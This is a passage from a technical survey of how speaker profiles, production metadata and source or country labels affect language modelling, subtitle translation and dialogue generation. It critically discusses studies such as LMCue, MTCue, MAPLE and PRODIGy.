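More recent work on role-playing uses stricter tests. For short dialogues, *PHASE-Tree* (2026) uses different characters for training and testing, and adds a second test on characters with unusual profiles, which it finds by clustering. For long dialogues, it also tests on later seasons, when a character's relationships and beliefs may have changed.

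The words that gained most on Cornell-rich also suggest that LMCue learned more about films than about people. Vincent and colleagues list the fifteen tokens whose log-likelihood rose most when LMCue had both inputs. Several name places, such as "casino", "space" and "camp". "Shark", "ship", "ocean" and "boat" suit any character in a film set at sea. Vincent and colleagues suspect that the training data included a few such films, and that LMCue learned to associate these words with similar metadata. Given the overlap, some of them may have been the same films. Only "cops" and "baby" might reflect how a particular person talks. Because the model had both inputs, we can't tell from the list which words the speaker profile alone would have made more likely.

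### Testing one field at a time

Someone has to research and write each profile, so it helps to know which fields are worth the effort. Vincent and colleagues fine-tuned LMCue separately on each speaker field and measured how far perplexity fell. They also asked the two annotators to rate each field from 1 to 10 on how hard the information was to find, how confident they were in it, and how long it took. They combined these ratings into an effort score for each field, with lower confidence raising the score.

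| Field | Reduction in perplexity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Description | about 5 to 6%, the largest | |
| Profession | about 5 to 6% | relatively low |
| Characteristic quote | about 5 to 6%, level with description on Cornell-rich | |
| Additional information (Cornell-rich only) | middle of the ranking | |
| Country of origin | among the smallest; 1 to 2% on Cornell-rich | |
| Age bracket | 1 to 2% on Cornell-rich, negligible on Zoo | |
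| Religion | 1 to 2% on Cornell-rich, negligible on Zoo | highest |

The description alone achieved 88.7% of the full speaker profile's reduction on Cornell-rich and 91.9% on Zoo. Profession gave the most benefit for the effort, since it was easy to collect and among the three most helpful fields on both collections. Religion gave the least, because it took the most effort to collect and helped least. Vincent and colleagues list gender among neither the strongest nor the weakest fields.

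These percentages overstate how much each field helps. They compare LMCue with the smaller baseline of 91 million weights, so they include the effect of LMCue's extra weights as well as the field's content. If the experiment used the main test lines, description alone would lower perplexity by roughly 4% against the full-size baseline. Age, religion and country would do worse than no profile at all, as Vincent and colleagues acknowledge.

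The experiment also can't show what profession adds once the model has a description. The sample description of Galvin, the attorney, begins with law school and a job at a Boston law firm, so the word "attorney" adds little to it. An annotator with time for two fields might do better with a description and a quote, but testing fields one at a time can't confirm this. Vincent and colleagues didn't test the production fields individually either. Genre was always combined with the plot, the writers and the other production fields, so its own contribution is unknown.

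Vincent observes that fields with more varied values seem to be more useful. Age bracket has five possible values. Professions are far more varied, and the most common one in Cornell-rich, high school student, accounts for only about 3% of the corpus. Descriptions are presumably almost all different.

The pattern may arise because varied fields give more information about a person. But a field with a different value for every speaker also identifies the speaker, and a random code would do that equally well. If the test speakers had other lines in the training data, as in the main test, the ranking can't distinguish these explanations. Repeating the single-field experiment on the held-out speakers would help. Until someone does, the case for descriptions is weaker for new characters than for familiar ones.

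The quote is also a sample of the speaker's own words, so it can directly show sentence length, slang and politeness, which LMCue would otherwise have to infer from a word like "attorney".

Modern role-playing models also depend on detailed profiles. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on characters from novels and compared two kinds of profile. The full profile, about 2,000 tokens long, covers the character's history, relationships, knowledge and way of speaking. The brief one, about 100 tokens long, gives little more than a name and core personality. With the brief profile, a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way kept only 71% of its full-profile performance. A new training method raised this to 86% by making the model store more character knowledge in its weights. However, a model can't have stored the history of a character someone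 has just invented, so those facts have to be in the profile.

### Age and gender against a person's own words

Much of the earlier work used only the profile fields that did badly here. King and Cook describe a 2017 study in which Lynn and colleagues used age, gender and personality to improve models that detect sentiment and sarcasm. Those models classify text, though, so their success doesn't show that age and gender help predict someone's next word.

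King and Cook tested that directly on a collection of posts by 19,320 bloggers. They trained a general language model on about 116 million tokens from 19,290 of them and tried to adapt it to the ten who had written most. These ten were six men and four women aged 14 to 47, with between 226,000 and 446,000 tokens each. For each blogger, King and Cook set aside 10,000 tokens for testing and adapted the model with anything from 100 tokens to all the remaining text, using three methods:

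- Interpolation, as in the film experiment, averages the probabilities of two models, here the general one and one trained only on the blogger's text.
- Continued training is fine-tuning of the general model on the blogger's text.
- Priming feeds the text through the network before the test, which changes its internal state but not its weights. This is close to what prompting does today.

Priming gave the lowest perplexity when there were fewer than 10,000 tokens of the blogger's text, and interpolation gave the lowest when there were more. Continued training needed about 10,000 tokens before it improved on the general model. King and Cook also counted how often the right next word was among the model's top three guesses, since phone keyboards suggest three words. On that measure, priming with 1,000 tokens did better than the other methods with a blogger's entire text.

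They then repeated the experiment with other people's words. For each of the ten bloggers, they took random sentences from bloggers of the same age and gender. These groups ranged from 45 women aged 47 to 2,380 men aged 17. As a control, they used sentences from 20 other bloggers of any age or gender. The blogger's own text gave better results than either substitute with all three methods and at every amount of text, from 100 to 100,000 tokens.

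Age and gender did help a little. In *That ain't how I speak* (King, 2021), a dissertation that covers the same experiment, priming with text from people of the same age and gender worked better than priming with the random sample. Continued training on either kind of text could leave the model worse than before, which King attributes to the shuffled sentences. The demographic results appear only as graphs, so the exact size of the benefit is hard to determine.

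Vincent and colleagues suggest that King and Cook found demographic adaptation weak because they used only age and gender, and that fields such as description are much more useful. This is plausible for age, which did little on Cornell-rich and almost nothing on Zoo. The evidence on gender is less clear.

But the explanation leaves out a difference in method. King and Cook used bloggers' ages and genders to choose whose sentences to train or prime their model with, rather than giving it those facts as input. This conveys age crudely, because most of what a random 17-year-old blogger writes has nothing to do with being 17. The general model had probably also trained on many of the same bloggers already, so it could learn less from their sentences than from new text.

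Even with the whole speaker profile, LMCue did worse than fine-tuning for all five long-running speakers. King and Cook's results suggest that the cold start may not last long. Priming a model with just 100 tokens of a blogger's own text, about a paragraph, worked better than priming it with the same amount from people of the same age and gender.

### When extra detail adds error

Which profile fields help most can also depend on the task. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, to predict how many people would click on an advertisement for a jelly product. This is a cold-start problem too, since a new advertisement has no record of clicks. They compared the predictions with a week of real clicks from five groups of shoppers, who clicked 3,578 times in about 974,000 showings. A basic profile with age range, gender,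 parental status, income range and an interest in shopping gave a lower average error than richer profiles that added an occupation and a personality.

This is compatible with the finding that profession is one of the best fields, because the profiles describe different things. Galvin is an attorney, but a group of women aged 45 to 54 has many occupations, so any single occupation in the profile is wrong for most of them. Age was also unusually helpful because the best prompt included a statement that younger adults tend to ignore advertisements more than older ones do. This was true in the campaign, where the two groups aged 45 and over clicked on at least 0.6% of showings and the three younger groups on less than 0.3%. The campaign covered only one product and five groups, so the result may not carry over to other advertisements.

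## Translating dialogue with the speaker's profile

The tests of LMCue measured how well it predicts existing lines. A translation model has to write new ones, and the source sentence often doesn't fully determine the wording. "I was at home" has one form in English, but in Polish a man says "byłem w domu" and a woman says "byłam w domu". Vincent warns that systems without information about the speaker's gender tend to use the masculine form.

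Vincent and colleagues call this grammatical agreement. It also covers the gender and number of the people addressed, and choices such as formal "Sie" or informal "du" in German. Behavioural agreement is looser and concerns whether the wording suits the character and the situation. The two need different tests because a program can check a verb ending, but no rule determines whether a line suits a lighthearted family show.

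### MTCue and its baselines

MTCue, the translation model from which LMCue was cut down, encodes the source sentence and the context separately. In each layer, the decoder runs cross-attention over each of them and adds the results:

$$T' = \mathrm{Attn}(T, S) + \mathrm{Attn}(T, C),$$

where $T$ is the decoder's current state, $S$ the encoded sentence and $C$ the encoded context. The context can therefore change which word comes next, and nothing in the sum guarantees that the sentence will outweigh it.

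Vincent and colleagues trained MTCue on 5 to 15 million pairs of subtitle lines per language pair. The training data included production metadata and up to five preceding lines as context, but no speaker profiles. MTCue has 105 million weights. The parameter-matched baseline has 107 million, with the extra weights in a larger sentence encoder, and a smaller baseline has 66 million.

They scored the translations with BLEU, which counts the word sequences shared with a human translation, and COMET, a neural network that compares meaning. Higher scores are better on both. Across eight translation directions (English to and from German, French, Polish and Russian), MTCue beat the small baseline by 1.51 BLEU and 3.04 COMET, but beat the baseline of matched size by only 0.88 and 1.58. So about half of the apparent COMET gain came from the larger network.

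The gain over the matched baseline was also larger for translation out of English, averaging 2.65 COMET, than for translation into English, where it averaged 0.52. This would be expected if much of the benefit is grammatical, because English rarely marks gender or formality and a translator into English seldom needs to know them.

Another model of 107 million weights gave each distinct context value its own learned code, with no built-in similarity between related values. It scored 36.02 BLEU and 57.60 COMET, about the same as MTCue's 36.16 and 57.45. For ordinary production metadata, such codes seem nearly as good as text. The next tests show that the text encoder matters when the model is given a kind of context that was absent from training.

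### Controlling the grammar

One test of English-to-Polish translation specifies the speaker's gender, the gender and number of the people addressed, and the formality, in 38 possible combinations. Vincent and colleagues gave MTCue these facts as short English sentences, such as "I am a man" and "I'm talking to a group of people". MTCue had never trained on such sentences, yet 80% of its translations agreed with them, compared with 68% for a model without context. Training with 190 labelled examples, five for each combination, raised MTCue's agreement above 90%. With all 5.1 million examples labelled, both MTCue and the model with arbitrary codes exceeded 99%.

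MTCue reached 100% accuracy on a German formality test without training on formality labels. Replacing its text encoder with arbitrary codes lowered accuracy to 50%, which is chance level because the test requires each sentence in both registers.

Even an ordinary line of dialogue could set the register. All the translations were formal when the context was "Then why are you still in my office?" and informal when it was "What's wrong with you?" So MTCue can infer a grammatical choice from text that doesn't mention grammar. If a film's metadata suggests the wrong relationship between two characters, MTCue can presumably infer the wrong choice.

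### Pointwise mutual information

For behavioural agreement, Vincent and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable a text becomes when its context is known. For a translation $H$ and its context $C$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(C,H) = \log\frac{p(H \mid C)}{p(H)} = \log p(H \mid C) - \log p(H).$$

LMCue computes the first probability using the speaker profile and the production metadata, and a plain language model computes the second. Vincent and colleagues trained new pairs of these models on dialogue in each target language.

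Suppose the plain model gives one translation a probability of 1 in 10,000, and LMCue, which has the details of a cooking show, gives it 3 in 10,000. Using natural logarithms, the translation's PMI is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. A second translation falls from 20 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000 when the show's details are added, so its PMI is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, even though it is still more than three times as probable as the first. PMI is high for wording that is distinctive of the context, and a line that would suit any show scores about zero however apt it is.

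PMI averaged over tokens is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' perplexities. LMCue's earlier drop in perplexity on Zoo, from 18.41 to 17.21, corresponds to a PMI of about 0.067 per token. The translation scores below are similar in size, so they are probably per-token averages too.

### Results in French, German and Polish

The test material was about 7,700 professionally translated lines from three of ZOO Digital's series: a documentary, a cooking competition and a scripted drama. Vincent and colleagues fine-tuned MTCue and its matched baseline in two settings. In one, the training data contained no episodes of the series being tested. In the other, it included that series' remaining episodes, as it would for a company halfway through translating a season. About half of the training lines came with the speaker's age bracket, profession, country and description, and 95.5%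 had the speaker's gender.

| PMI | French | German | Polish | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translation | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.073 |
| Baseline, new series | 0.042 | −0.004 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| MTCue, new series | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0.049 | 0.041 |
| Baseline, familiar series | 0.040 | −0.006 | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| MTCue, familiar series | 0.069 | 0.012 | 0.072 | 0.051 |

MTCue closed about a third of the gap between the baseline and the professionals for new series, and about half for familiar ones. If the scores are natural logarithms per token, knowing the context makes a professional's ten-token line about 2.1 times as probable, compared with 1.7 times for MTCue on familiar series and 1.3 times for the baseline.

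The baseline scores above zero because some context-specific words can be translated without context. "Pan" is more common in cooking shows than elsewhere, but any competent system will translate it correctly. Training on other episodes raised the baseline's score only from 0.026 to 0.028, whereas MTCue reached 0.041 without that training.

One reason for caution is that the scoring models learned from the same translated dialogue as MTCue, and LMCue receives the same kinds of context through the same text encoder. If MTCue has picked up a mistaken association between a type of show and a word, LMCue may well have picked it up too and will reward it. BLEU and COMET provide a check, because they compare each translation with the professional one:

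| BLEU / COMET | French | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, new series | 34.89 / 23.69 | 35.71 / 28.59 | 31.13 / 31.50 |
| MTCue, new series | 35.73 / 25.81 | 36.22 / 29.29 | 31.62 / 32.66 |
| Baseline, familiar series | 35.06 / 23.75 | 36.15 / 29.75 | 31.59 / 32.83 |
| MTCue, familiar series | 36.14 / 27.04 | 36.90 / 30.53 | 32.18 / 31.95 |

MTCue did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was the COMET score for Polish on familiar series, which fell from 32.83 to 31.95, although Vincent and colleagues describe MTCue as significantly closer to the human translations in both settings. MTCue's PMI also came closest to the professionals' for Polish on familiar series (0.072 against 0.081). Its Polish may have lost some accuracy in becoming more typical of the shows, but the evidence is mixed because BLEU rose.

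### Coping, recipes and eggs

Vincent and colleagues print three examples, all from the cooking competition and all from that same Polish setting.

In the first, a contestant says "We're okay, we're doing just fine, just..." The baseline translated this as "Nic nam nie jest" ("We are fine"), which Polish speakers would use after a fall or another sudden mishap. MTCue produced "Radzimy sobie" ("We're coping"), which suits people working under pressure for hours. PMI was −0.35 for the baseline and 0.32 for MTCue, which also scored higher on COMET. This is an example of behavioural agreement because both translations are grammatical but only MTCue's fits the scene.

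The second line is "Best think up some new recipes." The baseline used a verb form that addresses one person. MTCue produced "Let's think up some new recipes", which suits a show where families compete as teams. MTCue's translation had the higher PMI (−0.51 against −0.76), but the baseline's had a slightly higher COMET score. Vincent and colleagues report that PMI was consistently higher for translations with the right gender and number in the cases they examined, so it also reflects some grammatical agreement.

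Another example is the line "Try the balls", where "balls" probably means meatballs or dough balls. The baseline translated the word as footballs and got a PMI of −0.55. MTCue translated it as eggs and got 1.02, by far the highest PMI of the six translations. Both translations are wrong, and the baseline's got the higher COMET score.

The formula explains the result because it contains the translation and the context but not the English sentence. A fluent remark about food therefore scores well in a cooking show, whatever the contestant said. For this reason, Vincent and colleagues recommend using PMI only alongside a measure of translation quality. PMI also can't separate the effect of information about the speaker from that of information about the show, because LMCue received both at once. The description "family cooking competition show" would be enough to produce all three examples,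 since none depends on a particular contestant's age, profession or character.

None of these scores measures how much work is left for the person who corrects the translation. Vincent's thesis also includes an evaluation in which professionals corrected machine-translated drafts (post-editing) of television subtitles, from English into German and French. The evaluation did not include Polish, the language of the egg mistake.

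### Large language models as subtitle translators

Pramodya, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Movie Subtitles by Large Language Models using Movie-meta Information*, put facts about the film in the prompts of three large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Translating from English to German, GPT-4o scored 26.83 BLEU when told only that the line came from a film. Adding the genre gave 27.08, the plot summary 27.30 and the title 27.33.

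Two native speakers each of Spanish, German and French ranked GPT-4o's translations of 40 lines. In all three languages, they preferred the translations made without the genre or the summary to those made with either. Including the title helped in Spanish and German but not in French. The sample is small, but it suggests that gaining a fraction of a BLEU point doesn't guarantee a better subtitle.

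These prompts contained no facts about the speaker. Ito, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Driven and Reference-Guided Data Augmentation for Subtitle Translation*, used character descriptions to create training data. A large model described a character from each run of five subtitle lines, for example as "a commanding leader". It then rewrote other lines as if addressed to such a person, so that "I'm your friend" became "I'm your loyal ally". It translated each new line, guided by the human translation of the original, and the team fine-tuned a smaller model on the results.

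For *Spider-Man 3* in French, fine-tuning on ordinary paraphrases gave 37.99 BLEU. Using character descriptions raised this to 38.70, using the human translations as guides raised it to 42.52, and using both raised it to 43.91. The descriptions added 0.7 to 1.4 points and the human translations about 5. As with King and Cook's bloggers, samples of the actual wording helped far more than facts about a person. However, the descriptions were of the listener, and the fine-tuned model received no profile when it translated the film.

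*Breaking Babel* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system, built at Amazon, in which several language-model agents translate a series and share a memory of its characters, terminology, background and idioms. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also assigned the penalties for errors. Removing the memory raised the average penalty across six languages from 0.97 to 1.74, more than removing any other component. Losing the character profiles may explain part of the increase, but Jin and colleagues removed the whole memory at once, and losing consistent terminology could explain much of it.

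Any such system also has to know who is speaking, which subtitle files often don't record. *Hermes the Polyglot* (2026) describes a system that labels each line with its speaker, partly by matching voices, to help translate pronouns.

When no profile exists, a model can invent one, but this has risks. In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025), GPT-4o wrote biographies for the speakers in a dialogue before adapting it to other languages. The biographies and a summary of the conversation raised the scores that GPT gave the results, though those scores may not match human judgement. At first, every dialogue had one man and one woman, and 88% still did after the researchers asked for more variety. One non-binary character became a man in German and Italian but stayed non-binary in Chinese.

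## Country and source labels in training data

LMCue needed special training before profiles improved its predictions, whereas GPT-4o used facts about a film directly from its prompt. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether a model must be trained with labels to use them, or whether supplying them at the time of use is enough. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this directly in *MAPLE*, using labels for the source and country of news articles. These labels record where a text was published, not who is speaking, so the results apply to speaker profiles only by analogy.

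A character's country of origin did little to improve LMCue's predictions, but country can determine the answer to a factual question. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions in 12 languages, such as when the tax year ends, without naming a country. In languages other than English, the models gave the US answer in 50% of responses on average, although it matched the local answer in only 26% of cases.

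### Crossing training with use

Mukherjee and colleagues trained models from scratch on English-language news from 18 countries. In one version of the training text, each article began with its web address, country and continent. The other version had the same articles without these labels. The architecture, training settings and budget of 41.9 billion tokens were the same for both versions. The models had 500 million, 1 billion or 3 billion weights.

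The main test has 1,700 multiple-choice questions whose right answer depends on the country. In one, a province expands full-day kindergarten and the model has to pick the likely name of the programme, which is "JK-SK" for Canada and "Pre-K-K" for the United States. The word "province" suggests Canada, so the question isn't completely neutral. GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions and automatic checks filtered them. Three annotators then reviewed a sample of 50, and a majority accepted 46.

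The model sees each question twice, once with each country's label. Let $s(a \mid \ell)$ be the average log-probability per token of answer $a$ given label $\ell$. With $t$ for the first country and $c$ for the second, the model switches correctly if

$$s(a_t \mid \ell_t) > s(a_c \mid \ell_t) \quad\text{and}\quad s(a_c \mid \ell_c) > s(a_t \mid \ell_c).$$

In the example, "JK-SK" must score higher with the Canadian label and "Pre-K-K" with the American one.

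The table gives the switching rates for all four combinations. The last column shows perplexity on 1,000 news articles for a separate pair of 1B models with a slightly different architecture.

| Labels in training | Labels at use | Switching, 1B | Switching, 3B | Perplexity, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0% | 9.97 |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% | 10.45 |
| No | Yes | 6.04% | 21.36% | 9.85 |
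| Yes | Yes | 7.78% | 24.13% | 9.33 |

The zeros are inevitable because the two prompts are identical without labels. The last two rows show the effect of training, since both models receive labels at use. Training with labels raised the switching rate by 1.74 percentage points at 1B and 2.77 at 3B, or about 30 and 47 more pairs out of 1,700. The 3B model trained without labels reached 89% of the switching rate of the one trained with them, so most of the switching on this task came from supplying the label at use.

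Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the benefit of label training grows with model size. The benefit did grow in percentage points, but it fell from 29% to 13% as a share of the untrained rate. The two sizes also had different prompts. The 3B prompt included an instruction to answer for the named country and "not a different country", which may explain some of the jump from 6% to 21%. Each model comes from a single training run, so random variation between runs could account for part of a gap this small.

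The switching rates are also low in absolute terms. Choosing at random between the two answers each time would produce a correct switch in 25% of pairs. The models mostly fell short of that because they preferred the same answer under both labels. On a stricter measure, which requires the right choice among all four options both times, the 3B model trained and used with labels succeeded on about 9% of pairs.

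The perplexity results differ from the quiz results. Supplying labels to the model trained without them lowered perplexity by only 1.2%, while training with labels lowered it by a further 5.3%. The difference from the quiz may be because its prompts also stated the country in an ordinary sentence, which any model trained on news can use. A bare web address at the top of an article is probably much less useful to a model that has never trained with one there.

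The second row of the table shows that the model trained with labels did about 5% worse than the plain baseline when the labels were missing.

### Two causes in one comparison

Mukherjee and colleagues also report larger gains, of 6.7 points at 1B and 9.2 at 3B, in how often the model chose the right answer for the first country. These figures compare a model that had labels in both training and use with one that had none. Without labels, nothing in the input identified the country the question was about, so some of the gain comes simply from supplying that information. On questions that already named the country, the gains were only 0.9 and 2.1 points.

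Mukherjee and colleagues also gave the labels to 20 existing models from other developers, none of which had gone through MAPLE's training. The results suggest how much labels can achieve when they are supplied only at use. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, gained 8.8 points, nearly as much as the 3B MAPLE model, and switched correctly on 25.3% of pairs. Across the 20 models, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 11.2. One Llama model lost 8.5 points on the questions that already named the country, so a label the model doesn't need can apparently reduce accuracy.

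Telling a model where the user lives provides similar evidence. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when the question specified Japan. They then tested seven models on cultural questions. English questions that began with "I live in" and the country's name usually led to better answers than the same questions in the local language without that sentence, often by more than 10 percentage points, so the knowledge was already in the models. The sentence also made short stories more uniform and more stereotyped, which is a serious drawback if the profile is meant to produce dialogue.

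### Which labels helped

Mukherjee and colleagues trained 1B-parameter models with different combinations of labels and compared their perplexity to find out which label mattered. The web address alone gave nearly all the benefit. Country or continent alone helped less, and adding either to the web address changed little.

This is partly because about 43% of the web addresses already contain a country code, usually in an ending such as ".uk". The address also identifies the newspaper, which has its own topics and style.

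MAPLE's web addresses may have helped simply because addresses often contain words from the headline. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that web addresses lowered training loss faster than other labels did, and attributed this to the model copying words from the address into its predictions. The single-label tests measured perplexity, not whether the model switched its answer to suit a country, so they can't show that the address is the best label for that purpose.

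Labels could not make up for missing text. Mukherjee and colleagues trained further models on text from three of the four continents and tested them on the fourth. These models had higher perplexity than a model trained on all four, whether or not they had labels. A Kenya label can only help a model select from what it has already learned about Kenya. The same presumably applies to a profile that gives a profession missing from the training data.

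Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the model that used the labels became less accurate as they corrupted the labels on a larger share of questions.

### Outside benchmarks

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the models on six existing benchmarks. At 3B, including labels both in training and in use raised accuracy by 13.5 points on BLEnD (everyday knowledge in different cultures), 8.4 on GlobalOpinionQA (survey opinions by country) and 5.1 on NormAd (whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country). They describe only these three gains as statistically significant, but their table shows that the gain of 3.9 points on culturally sensitive exam questions is also significant, since its confidence interval (0.5 to 7.3) excludes zero. The other two benchmarks showed no clear gain.

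These comparisons again change training and use together, but for GlobalOpinionQA the existing models provide some evidence that training mattered. When those models received labels only at use, their accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.4 points, far below MAPLE's 8.4. This evidence is indirect because the models also differ from MAPLE in their training text and in many other ways.

### Faster training with source labels

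Labels in training can also help a model that never receives them afterwards. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They used plain text for the last 10% so that the model would learn to work without labels. After training on 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% on ten tasks, compared with 55.7% for a baseline trained without labels. The baseline needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. A model trained with labels throughout averaged only 50.3% when tested without them.

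Gao and colleagues also tested models trained with and without source labels by putting invented but suitable web addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, before the test questions. The addresses raised the average score by 0.1 points for the model trained without labels and by 0.5 points for the model trained with them. Most of the effect of adding labels at use therefore depended on training, unlike in MAPLE's switching test. A model trained without labels has still learned what a country's name means, but an invented web address gives it little information.

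Another experiment replaced every domain name with a random string, and the average was still 56.7%. For web pages, the label only had to show which texts belonged together. But a random string can't help with a source that was absent from training, just as a speaker vector can't help with an unseen speaker. This experiment resembles the test with random codes that would show whether LMCue learned from the content of its profiles.

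The size of the saving is uncertain. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) could not reproduce the result with Gao and colleagues' two-stage method, although they used different data and tests. When they instead used full web addresses and mixed in some unlabelled text throughout training, their model needed only 60 billion tokens to match a baseline trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic and format, or for coarse quality ratings, brought no such saving.

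Fan, Hashemi and colleagues later found that finer labels did help. A quality score rounded to one of three levels had no benefit, but the same score with one more digit worked about as well as a web address. This is consistent with LMCue, where descriptions and professions helped more than age brackets. The evidence is less clear for labels that describe the writer. In *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained models with authors' group attributes (such as being over 45), with individual traits, and with both. No approach was best across all five tasks.

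A label that doesn't speed up training can still be useful for controlling the output. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi amplified the effect of a label $c$ by changing the scores $z$ that the model gives each token before they become probabilities:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{plain}} + \gamma\,(z_c - z_{\text{plain}}).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ uses the label normally, and a higher value exaggerates its effect. The models continued 50 openings of health texts, and GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 10. With a health label and $\gamma = 1.5$, the label-trained model's rating rose from 8.01 to 9.07, while the plain baseline's fell from 7.75 to 7.66. Too much amplification produces nonsense. For example, with a label for fashion blogs and $\gamma = 4$, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

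### Why short prompts can fail

In the tests by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, the model trained with web addresses scored clearly higher than the baseline when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8% against 46.7%), but barely higher without them (46.9% against 46.7%). Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues had already found a stronger version of this pattern in an artificial language in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025).

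They generated sequences of symbols from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. The labels revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. Half the training sequences had labels and half had them hidden. The models then received the start of a new sequence, without labels, and had to complete it grammatically:

| Choices labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
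|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With a five-token prompt, training with three or five labels made results much worse. With longer prompts, one or three labels improved results modestly, but five gave no clear benefit at any prompt length.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. For a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and possible labels $j$,

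$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\; p(j \mid x).$$

The model has to infer the label from the prompt, $p(j \mid x)$, and predict the text given that label, $p(y \mid x, j)$. Labels in the training data make the prediction easier to learn, but they also give the model less practice at inferring the label, because it is often already given.

Suppose that, when they infer the right country, a label-trained model answers 90% of questions correctly and a plain model answers 75%. From a short prompt, the label-trained model infers the right country half the time and the plain model 80% of the time. If a wrong country always leads to a wrong answer, the label-trained model scores 45% and the plain model 60%. With a longer prompt, both might infer the right country 95% of the time, and the label-trained model would score 86% and the plain model 71%.

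To check the first part, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from each network's internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers performed at about chance for the models trained with three or five labels, but much better for the model trained without labels. The gap had largely closed by 50 tokens.

The explanation fits less well with the finding that all the models had almost identical next-token loss when run without labels, even at the fifth token. If some were much worse at inferring the grammar from a short prompt, their early predictions should have been worse too. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better prediction given the label makes up for worse inference of the label, but it would be surprising if the two effects cancelled so exactly at every position.

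The failure also occurred only when the models were used without labels. When Higuchi and colleagues supplied the labels, the label-trained models' loss was substantially lower. A developer who trains a model with profiles therefore has to plan for users who don't provide one.

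## Large language models writing dialogue from a profile

When a model writes a character's next line from scratch, it has no source sentence to determine most of the line's meaning, as it would in translation, and there is no single right answer to score the line against. Researchers instead measure how well the model predicts the scriptwriter's line, ask people which of several lines they prefer, test whether a judge can tell who is speaking, or compare thousands of generated lines with thousands of human ones. These tests often give conflicting results about whether a profile helped.

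The models that wrote the dialogue in these experiments had at most about 32 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

### Biographies, personality types and gender

Occhipinti, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2024) based *PRODIGy* on the same film dialogues that Vincent and colleagues annotated for Cornell-rich. They selected 339 characters with at least 50 conversations each and collected four kinds of information: gender, personality type, a biography of five to ten sentences, and the character's other lines as a sample of style. The personality types follow the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or questions, such as introvert or extravert. Users of a fan website had voted on each character's type. The biographies are in the first person, so Mozart's begins "I am a composer."

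The team fine-tuned one conversational model from 2020, DialoGPT, on these dialogues. They prompted another from 2022, GODEL, without further training. Unlike LMCue, both models also received the conversation so far. The table gives their perplexity on the last line of conversations by characters who were absent from the training data:

| Input besides the conversation | DialoGPT, fine-tuned | GODEL, prompted |
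|---|---|---|
| None (plain baseline) | 541.16 | 24.00 |
| Gender | 87.92 | 13.65 |
| Personality type | 89.30 | 12.46 |
| Biography | 98.27 | 20.43 |
| Gender and personality type | 91.50 | 12.46 |
| All three | 91.65 | 28.96 |

The two columns can't be compared, because the models have different vocabularies. Within each column, Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles strongly improve prediction. They suggest that gender did so well because men and women speak differently in these films.

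The drop from 541 to 88 is far too large to come from knowing the speaker's gender. It amounts to 2.6 bits of information per token, whereas a field with two possible values carries at most one bit for the whole line. DialoGPT's top guess for the next word was also right almost as often without a profile (29.8% of the time) as with gender (30.6%). The baseline without a profile must have had some other handicap, perhaps an input format it never learned to handle. GODEL's improvement with gender, 0.8 bits per token, is implausible for the same reason.

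Comparisons between models that all had a profile are safer. For new characters, the biography did worse than gender or personality type in both models, whereas in LMCue the description was the most useful speaker field. GODEL did worse with all three fields than with no profile.

Occhipinti and colleagues also trained DialoGPT on other lines by the test characters. Perplexity was then 58.95 with the biography and 58.32 with gender, but 55.25 with a character ID, an arbitrary label that only shows which lines belong to the same person. Adding the biography to the ID lowered perplexity by less than 1%, to 54.89. For familiar characters, the ID alone did better than any written field. This test is close to the experiment with random codes that would settle what LMCue learned from its profiles.

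### What readers preferred

Six graduate students then ranked five candidate replies to each of 100 conversations. One reply was the scriptwriter's, one came from the plain baseline, and three came from DialoGPT models fine-tuned with a single profile field. The students saw the speaker's profile in half of the conversations. The table shows how often they preferred a profile-based reply to the plain one:

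| Field given to the model | Profile hidden from readers | Profile shown to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Personality type | 45.0% | 49.6% |
| Gender | 45.4% | 44.0% |

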